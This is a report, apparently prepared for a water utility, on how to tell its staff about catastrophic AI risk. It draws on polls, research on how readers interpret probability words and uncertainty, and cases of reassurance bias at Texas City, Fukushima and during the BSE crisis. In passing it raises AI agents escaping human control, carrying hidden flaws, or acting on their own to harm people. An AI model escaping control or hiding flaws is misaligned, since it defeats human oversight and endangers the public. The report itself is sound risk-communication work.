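| Jain | 29 May to 3 June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| YouGov | March | Very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| Anadolu Agency | 13 to 15 September | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

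Much of the spread probably comes from the wording. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent could truthfully call it both unlikely and very concerning. A manager could quote 27 percent to keep a briefing calm or 73 percent to argue for a bigger safety budget.

In the Politico poll, 17 percent of respondents called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", a far higher probability than any forecast on the evidence sheet. They may have meant it, or they may have picked the strongest option to show alarm. Finding out would take a follow-up question. People who think extinction is likely also don't necessarily treat AI as a top issue. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two issues. That is nearly everyone who thought it likely.

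People's views of how AI could cause a disaster are closer to the specialists'. When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about autonomous agents doing so. The evidence for misuse is stronger. But a forced choice doesn't show how many people worry about both, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

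Polls give little evidence that the warnings of September 2026 changed people's minds. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of 2,140 adults held that view in late September, in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) put the figure at 63 percent in February, and a YouGov poll put it at 71 percent in early May. The February and September figures are less similar than they look, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, whereas almost everyone in the September poll gave a definite view. Without the unsure, Pew's figure rises to 75 percent. Quinnipiac also found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had barely changed since March.

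Fear of extinction has grown, but over a longer period and among liberals rather than conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among American liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 percent. It is unclear how much of the rise came in September. Measuring that would require asking similar samples the same question before and after. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has two such waves, both from before September, and a third could build on them. The political split gives the utility a reason to keep party slogans out of its briefing, since some staff will hear a warning about AI as a political statement.

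### Fear for one's job and fear of catastrophe

Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry about AI was losing work to self-driving trucks. Theusch then brought up *Terminator*, the film in which robots kill nearly everybody, and concluded, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Many conversations at the utility will also include both fears.

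General questions about AI don't show which risks people are worried about. In spring 2026, 47 percent of Americans told YouGov (2026) that they felt "concerned" about advances in AI, but they might have meant their wages, their children's homework or the end of the world. Questions about work are more informative. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll found that 70 percent expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56 percent in April 2025. Far fewer employed people, 30 percent, feared that AI would make their own jobs obsolete, according to the technology news site TechSpot, though that was up from 21 percent a year earlier.

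Fear of losing a job to AI and fear of an AI catastrophe overlap at the extreme, because the Delphi panel counted inequality and unemployment among its 24 risks. An employer still has to treat them separately. The utility's managers can say whether they plan to cut the billing department, or promise an answer by a certain date, but nobody there can say whether AI will kill millions of people. If one email covers both, clerks may read the paragraph about catastrophe as a hint of redundancies, or suspect that managers are talking about the end of the world to avoid talking about jobs. Some operators might even take a drill in running the network by hand, which is meant to make sure the company can still rely on them, as a test of whether it still needs them.

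The utility should therefore answer the question about jobs first and separately, even if the answer is that managers haven't decided. Its questionnaire needs one item on "my job here in the next two years" and another that names a specific kind of large-scale harm. Interviewers should ask anyone who says they are worried about AI what they think would happen, and to whom.

### Sorting staff by what they can do

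Sorting staff by what they could do about the danger is more useful than sorting them by seniority or department, which would put people with very different choices in the same briefing. They might notice that something is wrong, stop it, report it or keep services running without AI. For some dangers, all they can do is understand what the danger is.

The misconceptions in the table are guesses for the interviews to confirm or throw out.

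| Group | What they can do | Decisions they face | Facts they need | Likely misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control rooms (150) | Notice, stop, keep services running | Whether to overrule an agent; when to disconnect it and run the network by hand | Which actions need no human approval; how to stop an agent and what else stops with it; how long manual running can last | "If it were wrong, an alarm would go off"; "it has been right for a year, so it is safe" |
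| IT and security (50) | Notice, stop, report | What each agent may access; when to cut the supplier's connection | Every account an agent can use; how attackers use AI; what happened at Hugging Face | "The supplier has tested it, so our setup is covered"; "an agent can only do what we intended" |
| Everyone else (1,800) | Notice, report, understand | Whether to give a password to an agent or a caller; whether to question an odd instruction | Whom to call, and that a false alarm will bring no blame; what specialists agree and disagree about | "Ten percent is the chance that our network fails"; "this is really about job cuts" |

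The last row is too coarse to use. A repair crew can refuse to dig on a work order generated by an agent until someone confirms it, which makes the crew a safety barrier in the meantime. Phone staff will have to explain an outage to customers before anyone knows its cause. The utility should split the 1,800 further wherever it learns from the interviews that only some of them face a particular decision.

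### Dangers that staff cannot affect

Sorting strictly by decision would mean telling a meter reader nothing about engineered pandemics or loss of control over AI, because a meter reader can do nothing about either at work. Yet the meter reader would be among the victims, and people generally want to know about dangers to their lives even if they can't prevent them. They also make decisions outside work. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of Americans supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, and anyone who votes or writes to a politician on that question needs the evidence. An employer may also count too few decisions as relevant because it has a stake in the agents.

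On the other hand, readers have limited attention, and every paragraph on human extinction leaves less of it for the paragraph about passwords. A water company has no special knowledge of extinction and is an odd place to learn about it. Staff can read about it elsewhere, although the headlines about the Delphi study suggest that they may be misinformed.

The objection justifies including these dangers, but not giving them much space. Everyone at the utility should get the same single page on catastrophic AI risk, drawn from the evidence sheet. The page should say plainly that the company cannot reduce most of these dangers and that specialists disagree about their size. Only the people who can use the detailed instructions should get them. Interviewers should end by asking employees what they want to know that nobody has explained. If 40 operators want to know whether AI could kill everyone,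 the briefing should address that question, even though they can't do anything about it from the control room.

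## Putting rare and uncertain dangers into words and numbers

The writer of the utility's single page on catastrophic AI risk must choose whether to express the likelihood of a catastrophe in words or numbers and, if numbers, which kind. Researchers have tested most of these choices, but mainly on climate reports, medicines, official statistics and COVID-19, so their findings are only a guide to how 2,000 utility workers would read a page about AI.

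### Probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a fixed vocabulary for probability. "Unlikely" means a chance below 33 percent, and "very unlikely" means below 10 percent. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked them to estimate the intended probabilities. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw the numbers beside each probability term.

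Without numbers in the sentence, the median reading of both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" was 33 percent. A table of definitions helped only slightly. With numbers in the sentence, the medians fell to 24 and 17 percent, respectively. Even then, people shown a figure of 10 percent or less typically gave a higher estimate.

Readers also took high-probability terms to mean something closer to the middle of the scale than intended. A quarter of them took "very likely", which means more than 90 percent, to mean less than 70 percent. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the same pattern in a much larger study, with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 responses. Putting numbers beside the words brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended meaning and made them more similar across languages.

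A manager who calls a disaster "very unlikely" to calm people may therefore leave many of them thinking the chance is one in three. In medicine, Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, reviewed ten randomized trials and found that people thought side effects more probable when leaflets gave the likelihood in words rather than numbers. Words can also understate a danger. If the head of IT security writes that attackers are "very likely" to use AI against the utility, some staff will take that as little better than even odds.

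Specialists don't agree on these words either. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 percent or less. One possible reason is that a 10 percent chance of setting off an avalanche is already high for someone about to ski the slope. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, each person uses such words fairly consistently, but people differ widely from one another, so a writer won't notice the problem by rereading a draft.

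Many organizations have tried to fix this with official definitions. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares their ranges for "likely", which are 66 to 90 percent at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66 to 100 at the IPCC and 60 to 90 at NATO. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) point out that few of these scales have been tested. Budescu reports that when they based the definitions on how people already use the words, about 40 percent of British and Australian readings matched, compared with 26 percent for the IPCC's definitions. Most readings still missed, so a glossary on the utility's intranet would help less than a number in the sentence itself.

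*Verbal probabilities* explains that organizations prefer words partly because numbers can seem more exact than the evidence allows. The worry is fair, but a rough number such as "less than 1 percent" avoids false precision and still rules out a chance as high as one in three.

Adding a number doesn't make a sentence clear if the event it describes is vague. The IPCC once described a "large abrupt transition" in ocean currents as very unlikely, and readers could disagree about what counts as large as well as about the probability. Budescu and colleagues advise writers to define the event before attaching a probability. The utility's page needs to do this for "catastrophe" because its sources define the word so differently.

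### Percentages, counts and ranges

Numbers can also mislead. In a 1997 experiment by the psychologist Kimihiko Yamagishi, people judged a cause of death riskier when it killed 1,286 people in 10,000 than when it killed about 24 in 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly. They seem to have reacted to the larger count and neglected the total. A writer can therefore make the same danger look larger by stating it per 10,000 people, or smaller by stating it per 100.

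In the summer of 2020, doctors and officials wanted to tell people their own chance of dying if they caught COVID-19. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues studied how to do this in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021), using four online surveys with 5,520 people in Britain, along with interviews. Half of the 14 people they asked about counts such as "190 out of 1000" found them hard to understand, and a few said that counts made the risk seem higher. The researchers recommend using mainly percentages, with a count out of 10,000 alongside, because the two formats pull people's impressions in opposite directions, though the effects were generally small.

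Most of those surveyed also wanted their risk as a number, not as a category such as "low" or "high". The interviewers also tried charts with a logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the risk instead of adding to it. Of the 29 people who commented, 21 found such a chart confusing or thought it misrepresented the risks. The utility's designer could give the forecasts on the evidence sheet in two separate sentences, which would be easier to follow than a logarithmic chart. The forecasts run from 2 percent to 70 percent, and the smallest would barely show on an ordinary scale.

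Counts suit some of the utility's messages better than others. "Operators rejected 3 of the last 100 valve changes that the agents recommended" is clear because there were 100 real recommendations. An AI catastrophe has no such group, so readers who see "21 in 100" may supply their own, as the headline writer did in turning an average probability of about 20 percent into one in five scientists. For a one-off event, a percentage is safer, with the event and the period named beside it. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical decision aids, recommends "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" over "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because the second leaves out who and when.

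A range shows that a figure is uncertain, and its width affects readers' estimates. When Budescu and colleagues put a narrow range beside "very unlikely", readers' own ranges were about 12 percentage points wide, compared with 20 for those who saw the IPCC's wider range. The researchers suggest matching the width of the range to the strength of the evidence. But people may not weigh the two ends equally, and some earlier experiments found that readers treated the upper end as the most reliable figure. An employee who reads "between 1 and 20 percent" could remember 20, so the writer should explain what each end stands for.

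### Time windows

Even a clear percentage means little without a time period. Suppose a danger has a 10 percent chance of happening within five years, and the chance is the same every year. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of five safe years is (1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.9, so *p* is 1 − 0.9^(1/5), or about 2.1 percent. The chance over ten years is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, and over a 30-year career it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent.

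A manager can truthfully describe the same danger as 2 percent, 10 percent or 47 percent, depending on the period the figure covers. The first will worry few people and the last nearly everybody. Converting all the figures on a page to the same period works reasonably well for storms or street faults, but not for AI, because the conversion assumes a constant yearly risk.

The risk from AI could rise as systems become more capable and companies give them more access, or fall as safeguards improve. Saeri and colleagues describe their panel's answers as judgements made at one moment in a rapidly changing field. The three patterns below all give a 10 percent chance over the first five years, after which the annual risk stays at its fifth-year level.

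| Pattern | Yearly chance, years 1 to 5 | Chance within five years | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.1% each year | 10% | 19% |
| Rising | 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% | 10% | 27% |
| Falling | 4%, 3%, 2%, 1%, 0.5% | 10% | 12% |

Nobody knows which pattern fits AI, so the utility should quote each forecast for its original period and not convert it to other periods. It should also give the end date. The Delphi panel's five years run to September 2030, so an email in December 2026 that applied the panel's figure to "the next five years" would add more than a year that the panelists did not consider. By then, less than four years of the panel's period would remain. If the risk were constant, a 21 percent chance over the full five years would leave about 16 percent for the remainder, but the risk may not be constant.

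### Comparisons with familiar dangers

People often ask for something to compare a number with. Freeman and colleagues found that comparisons helped only when the two dangers were alike. Seven of eight interviewees found it useful to compare COVID-19 with seasonal flu, but five of six thought the risk of accidental injury was irrelevant. People also described high and low risk by picturing someone, such as an old person in poor health, so the team recommends short descriptions of people at different levels of risk.

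Almost any familiar comparison can mislead when applied to an AI catastrophe. The Delphi panel's 21 percent estimate for weapons and cyberattacks is equivalent to about 4.6 percent a year if the risk is constant. British workers die in accidents at work at a rate of 0.37 per 100,000 a year. A manager who divided the first annual rate by the second could announce that an AI catastrophe is 12,000 times as likely as dying at work. Another manager could assume that the catastrophe would kill a million of the world's 8 billion people and calculate that each person's yearly risk is about 0.6 per 100,000, roughly one and a half times a British worker's risk of dying in an accident at work.

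Both calculations use the same figures. The first compares an event somewhere in the world with the death of one particular person. The second compares two risks of the same kind, but it treats the panel's minimum death toll as the expected toll. Some of the panel's catastrophes would kill nobody, and others could kill far more than a million people. Both calculations also compare a rate based on counts with an average of opinions.

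*A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* lists the usual conditions for a fair comparison, which are the same total, period and scale. For AI, the two figures should also rest on the same kind of evidence. The safest comparison is often between two versions of the same danger. The panel's figures of 21 percent without new safeguards and 12 percent with practical ones meet all four conditions. Unlike a comparison with car crashes, they also show employees that specialists think precautions would help.

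At the utility, operators could compare the length of a water outage caused by an agent's mistake with the length of the outage after the last big storm. This describes the severity in familiar terms without implying anything about the probability.

Medical guidance also advises giving both sides of a figure, such as the chance of dying and the chance of surviving. With AI risk, the second figure is easy to get wrong. If the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks is 21 percent, the other 79 percent is only the chance of no catastrophe from that cause, and it leaves out the panel's 23 other risks.

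### Disagreement between experts, and confidence in an estimate

An average can hide sharp disagreement between specialists, as the Delphi study's means do, and distort calculations based on it. Suppose half of a panel thinks there is no risk and the other half thinks the risk is 20 percent every five years. The average five-year estimate is 10 percent, which the constant-risk formula turns into 47 percent over 30 years. But applying the formula to each half separately gives zero and 74 percent, so the panel's average 30-year estimate is 37 percent.

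The utility should report the median answer and the range that holds the middle half of the answers. When the specialists fall into camps, it should give each camp's figure and explain why they differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey on the evidence sheet already reports separate medians for experts, superforecasters and the public. The Delphi paper gives averages, but Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so one of the utility's analysts could look there for the spread of individual answers. That spread matters most for catastrophe, because the panelists' overall severity scores clustered in the middle of the scale while their probabilities for the worst outcomes differed sharply.

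Likelihood and confidence are separate. Someone who has tested a fair coin can be very confident that it has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about a football match might also give one team a 50 percent chance, but with no confidence in the figure. A United States government climate report quoted in *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* states the two separately, calling an increase in extreme heat "virtually certain" and adding "high confidence" in brackets.

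The bracketed label works for readers who know the rating system. Clerks at the utility might take "21 percent (low confidence)" to mean that the danger is small, or that the company doubts there is one. A plain sentence, such as "There are no past cases to check this figure against," is better, and it also tells readers why confidence is low. That reason can differ from one claim to the next. There is good evidence that attackers use AI, but nobody has estimated the chance that the utility's own agents cause a regional blackout, though a few months of work would produce an estimate.

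### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

Managers may worry that employees will stop believing a company that admits how little it knows. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. In the first, participants read a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw the figure alone, some saw it with a range, and others saw it with a statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

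The measure of effect, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much individuals vary. Across the four experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15, and adding a vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. A randomly chosen reader who saw only the figure would trust it more than one who also saw the vague sentence about 65 times in 100. With a range, it would be 54 times in 100, close to the 50 expected if the range had no effect. Trust in the people who produced the number hardly changed with a range and fell slightly with the sentence. Adding only the word "estimated" or "around" had almost no effect, because readers didn't notice that the figure was uncertain.

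The team then ran a test on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers, giving some of them an unemployment rate with its range. Those readers saw the figure as less certain but trusted it just as much.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested the idea again with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Some participants read only that about 17 percent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, while others also saw the range of 10 to 34 percent. A second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, is more relevant to AI because it covered forecasts of deaths as well as current figures.

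*Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* (Wiedemann, Boerner and Freudenstein, 2021) reports less comforting results. In three small experiments, 344 German students read about electromagnetic fields from mobile phones and power lines. The researchers varied what was uncertain: whether phones cause harm such as headaches, how many cases of childhood leukaemia power lines might cause, or whether the official limits protect people well enough.

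| Experiment | Form of the uncertainty | Trust in the number or the protection | View of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments | Range | Slightly lower (*d* = −0.15) | No detectable change |
| The same | Vague sentence | Clearly lower (*d* = −0.55) | Slightly less trusted (*d* = −0.21) |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | Range | Slightly lower (0.15 on a 7-point scale) | No detectable change |
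| The same | Vague sentence | Lower (0.26 points) | Slightly less trusted (0.12 points) |
| Kerr and colleagues, Britain | Range | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| The same | Vague sentence | Lower (*d* = −0.25) | No detectable change |
| Wiedemann and colleagues, whether there is a hazard | "Likely" instead of a firm statement | Not measured | More doubt about the experts' competence |
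| Wiedemann and colleagues, how many cases | Range | Not measured | No detectable change |
| Wiedemann and colleagues, whether protection is enough | Sentence expressing doubt | No detectable change, but more fear | No detectable change |

The effect of a range is so small that it takes thousands of people to detect, which is probably why the 12-country study found it and the British one didn't. Vague sentences consistently do worse than ranges. Kerr and colleagues suggest that people dislike odds they can't measure more than odds they can, and a sentence that says only "it could be higher or lower" doesn't tell them by how much.

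The studies also differ in what is uncertain. A range around the number of leukaemia cases assumes there are some, whereas doubt about whether a hazard exists can make it seem that the experts haven't done their job. The researchers also asked different questions, with Kerr and colleagues asking whether the source was trustworthy and Wiedemann and colleagues asking whether the experts were competent. Someone can think an expert is honest and still doubt the expert's ability.

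Other researchers have found that trust rose after an admission of uncertainty, for example about earthquakes. In one study, though, people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less. The topic and the audience matter, and no way of stating uncertainty guarantees that staff will react well.

Catastrophic AI risk combines several conditions that make uncertainty harder to communicate. For loss of control, specialists dispute how the harm would come about and whether it would come about at all. Wiedemann and colleagues cite earlier work finding that people accept disagreement among experts less readily than imprecise measurement. They also describe a study of sea-level rise in which people accepted the message more readily when it gave the full range of outcomes, but not when it also said that some of the uncertainty could not be put into numbers. The utility has to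 make the same admission about AI, so it should expect to lose more trust than the unemployment experiments suggest, in addition to any distrust it has earned for other reasons.

Wiedemann and colleagues found no benefit from telling students about the gaps in knowledge behind an uncertainty. In the experiment on protection limits, the explanation only made the text harder to understand. Their wording may have been at fault, and they warn against drawing firm conclusions.

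None of this justifies hiding the uncertainty. Employees should trust a forecast of AI catastrophe less than an unemployment rate, so some loss of trust in the number means the message worked. Losing trust in the utility would be harmful, and the experiments suggest the utility can limit that loss by giving numbers where they exist and stating exactly what nobody knows. "We can't say how likely it is that AI escapes human control, and specialists' estimates run from under 1 percent to over 10" is better than "there is some uncertainty about this."

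### Generic and specific warnings about AI

Most employees already see the warning "AI can make mistakes" under a chat window every day. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial comparing this line with fuller warnings about using chatbots for health information. Of the 500 American adults who took part, 116 saw only the usual line. The other 384 worked through a series of cards, each naming a risk and showing an example conversation in which it occurred. Some saw general risks and others saw risks specific to health. About half also saw cards explaining the features of the technology that cause these problems, such as generating text by probability.

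Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 on a five-point scale after the usual line and 2.73 after the cards (*d* = −0.45). The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones. Explaining how the technology works made no statistically significant difference. Most importantly for an employer, the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI.

The cards affected people differently. Among people who saw only the usual line, those who knew least about AI trusted it most and felt surest about when to use it. The cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people, as a risk message should. But only people who already understood AI well became more confident in deciding when to rely on it, and those who don't enjoy analytical thinking became less confident. Many participants wrote that they would check important information, but few wrote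 what they would check or how. Some also misunderstood an example, including one who thought it showed an AI "able to pull a real person's medical records".

Part of the trial's effect may come from attention rather than content, because the people who read cards spent several minutes thinking about AI's faults, while the others could overlook a line at the bottom of a screen. Zhou and colleagues also measured how much people trusted AI, not whether they relied on it at the right moments. The AI errors in the trial, such as a wrong answer about diabetes, were far less serious than a catastrophe, so the results may not apply to catastrophic risk.

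Even so, the trial is the closest evidence available for the utility's 150 operators, who also decide case by case whether to accept an AI system's recommendations. Putting "AI can make mistakes" beside each recommendation would probably do very little. A warning that pairs a specific risk in the task with an action is more likely to work: "The agent can't see valves that crews have opened by hand today. Call the crew before you approve a change." Zhou and colleagues propose pairing risks with actions, but didn't test the idea.

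The result on explanations is compatible with the mental models method, which depends on showing people how a danger arises. People can tell what to do next from knowing that a tired operator is the last check before a valve opens, but not from knowing that a chatbot produces text by probability.

### One line of the evidence sheet, written three times

The utility's evidence sheet has a line on the Delphi study, and the part of it that concerns the utility most is the risk from weapons and cyberattacks. A first draft for the all-staff page might read:

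> "Experts say that a catastrophe caused by AI is unlikely but possible."

The sentence "Experts say an AI catastrophe is unlikely" is vague even though more definite information is available. Half of the employees might take "unlikely" to mean one chance in three or more. The sentence doesn't define a catastrophe or give a time frame, and "experts say" suggests an agreement that doesn't exist.

A second writer, who has read about the value of numbers and ranges, tries this:

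> "There is a 21.0 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in the next five years (range 15.1 to 27.5 percent)."

The version with decimals and a range looks much more careful, but it may be worse. The figure is for one of 24 risks over five years starting in 2025, and it assumes that nobody adds new safeguards. The decimals make it look like a measurement. The range is the most misleading part, because readers will take it as the spread of expert opinion when it is only the margin of error on the average.

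The third version is longer:

> "In late 2025 an international panel of AI specialists estimated the chance that people using AI for weapons or cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by September 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or similar damage to society. Their estimates averaged about 21 percent if nobody adds new safeguards, and about 12 percent if governments and companies take practical steps. Individual estimates varied widely, and there are no past cases to check them against, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. These estimates don't measure the chance that our own network will fail."

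The sentence on disagreement could still be stronger, because "far apart" is the kind of vague phrase that did badly in the experiments. Once an analyst has found the range that holds the middle half of the answers, the two ends of that range should replace the phrase. Some readers will still remember only "21 percent", so the last sentence rules out the misunderstanding that would matter most at work.

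This version takes about 100 words, up from 12 in the first. A single page has room for perhaps four claims at that length, and the sheet has nine, so the writer will have to drop more than half of them instead of shortening them all.

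## Reassurance bias: how organizations understate danger

Reassurance bias is the tendency of organizations to describe a danger as smaller or better controlled than the evidence supports. It usually comes from several ordinary motives at once. For example, the utility's managers still have to approve the new paragraph on weapons and cyberattacks before any employee reads it. The communications director may want to cut "about 21 percent" in case it frightens people. The lawyers may object to any mention of the company's own network, and the head of operations, who chose the AI agents, may add a line about how well they work. Each change would make the page a little more reassuring without anyone lying.

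### The fear of panic

Managers often defend a calm message by saying that people would otherwise panic, but Enrico Quarantelli, who helped found the Disaster Research Center in 1963, found that panic was rare in disasters. Sociologists have studied the question since the early 1950s by interviewing survivors about what they did. Quarantelli used "panic" to mean flight in which people think only of saving themselves. It usually happened only when people believed that escape routes were closing, that they were powerless, and that nobody would help. Far more often, people doubted the warning, looked for confirmation, and left with the people they knew.

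Lee Clarke reached the same conclusion in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002), written after the attacks on the World Trade Center, where nearly everyone below the floors the aircraft hit got out, mostly in good order. *Elites and Panic* (2008), by Clarke and Caron Chess, argues that people in authority fear panic in others, sometimes cause it, and sometimes panic themselves.

This research applies only partly to AI. Most of it concerns fires, floods and earthquakes, which people can see and run from. Defining panic as selfish flight also leaves out hoarding, sleeplessness and resignations. Radiation is a closer comparison because nobody can see it. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in Pennsylvania in 1979, the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and roughly 144,000 people left the area. In the Brazilian city of Goiânia in 1987, after scavengers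 broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine, about 112,000 people came forward for screening, and 249 of them were found to be contaminated.

Neither crowd panicked in Quarantelli's sense. Leaving made sense when officials were contradicting each other, and so did queuing for a test. But both responses were far larger than the authorities had planned for. The utility therefore has no good reason to expect staff to abandon the control room over a page on catastrophic AI risk, but it should expect many questions, some worry and perhaps a few angry meetings, and have people ready to answer.

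### "No evidence of harm"

Four years without an AI catastrophe since ChatGPT's release rule out very little, and the same calculation applies to the utility's agents. If they have recommended 1,000 valve changes and none has led to an accident, the chance of an accident could still be as high as about 0.3 percent per change. At 20,000 changes a year, that would mean about 60 accidents a year.

How much a lack of evidence means depends on whether anyone would have noticed the harm. Suppose the security team thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an agent has a hidden flaw. If a test that catches such flaws nine times in ten finds nothing, that chance falls to about 9 percent. If a test that catches them one time in ten finds nothing, it falls only to about 47 percent. In both cases the team can truthfully write "we found no evidence of a flaw", and most readers will take that as evidence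 that there is none.

The British government made this mistake with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which vets identified in 1986. In 1989 an expert working party judged the risk to humans remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if that judgement was wrong. Ministers repeated the judgement far more than the warning. In May 1990, after a cat died of a similar disease, the chief medical officer declared beef safe for everyone, and the agriculture minister offered his young daughter a burger in front of the cameras. Nobody had yet fallen ill, but the human disease takes years to appear, so the absence of patients in 1990 was very little evidence that beef was safe.

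In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably infected people. By the time Lord Phillips's inquiry reported in October 2000, 77 people had died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says*. Phillips found that ministers had run a campaign of reassurance to prevent consumer panic and protect beef exports, but had not deliberately lied. Many believed their own reassurances. The Independent quotes the inquiry's report: "In their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen."

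Phillips also found that officials had failed to explain to the people carrying out the precautions, such as removing the riskiest parts of each carcass, that humans might be in danger. Someone who thinks a rule is a formality will follow it less carefully. The utility's operators are also taking a precaution when they check the agents' recommendations, and a memo that calls the agents safe gives them a reason to check less.

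Phillips recommended that advisers should not water down a risk assessment for fear of alarming the public. This had happened repeatedly during the epidemic.

### Legal caution and commercial interest

Company lawyers have a reason to cut a sentence such as "our operators may be unable to run the network by hand", or to replace it with something vague, because an opposing lawyer could read it aloud in court after a long outage. Some managers also avoid hearing about risks. For *Averting Disaster Before It Strikes*, Chernov, Ayoub and colleagues (2023) interviewed 100 practitioners at 65 companies that run power stations, mines, chemical plants and other critical infrastructure, and 27 of the practitioners said that senior managers do this so that nobody can hold them responsible later. After some major accidents, executives escaped criminal liability by claiming ignorance, while subordinates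 who could not make that claim were punished.

Businesses can have a commercial reason to understate danger, since admitting it may mean paying to fix it and losing customers in the meantime. Maxim and colleagues limited their advice on food safety mainly to public bodies, partly because economic considerations may influence what businesses tell people about risk.

Both motives were present at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Its defences were designed for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2008 the company's staff calculated that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power to the plant. TEPCO's managers saw that risk mainly as something that might shut down reactors or weaken the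 company in lawsuits.

The regulator should have been a check on this. Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident* reports that the commission described the relationship between the regulator and the company as "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to control. For years the industry and the government had assured the public that the plants were safe, and they seem to have convinced themselves. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, concluded in 2015 that a major factor in the accident was a widespread assumption in Japan that its plants were too safe for such an accident.

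On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about as high as the one calculated in 2008 flooded the backup generators, and the cores of three reactors melted. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. TEPCO avoided the word "meltdown" for two months, and a company-appointed panel later found that TEPCO's president had told staff not to use it.

Legal caution can also make organizations more candid. California now forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models. Managers at the utility could ask the lawyers to explain in writing why they want to remove a sentence and whether they think it is untrue. The lawyers would then probably cut less.

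### How bad news softens on its way up

An operator at the utility might write in the log: "The agent told me to open the wrong valve twice this week. The second time I was on the phone and nearly approved it." The shift supervisor's weekly summary might shorten this to "two wrong recommendations, both caught", and the control-room manager's monthly report to "operator checks working well". The directors would then read "no incidents". Each version is accurate, but by the end a near miss has become a reason to leave things as they are.

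The alarming part of a warning can get lost on its way up an organization even when most people are conscientious. If four people in a row each pass it on 80 percent of the time, it reaches the top only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴).

The best-documented example is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held 370 interviews. Its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) gives an unusually complete record of who had warned whom.

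In late 2004 consultants surveyed 1,080 employees at the refinery, and in January they reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers told them that managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about disaster. On 15 March 2005 the site's safety plan warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the head of the site sent supervisors a summary of the consultants' findings, with the added comment that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

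The "best ever" claim rested on the injury rate, the number of recorded injuries per 100 workers. Most of these injuries are slips, cuts and falls, which have little to do with whether a tower full of flammable liquid will overflow. BP also counted a death the same as any other recorded injury, so the three deaths at the site in 2004 hardly moved the rate. Annual leaks and spills rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The three major accidents of 2004 did not appear in the safety reports to BP's board. A group vice president told the CSB that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because the injury rate was improving.

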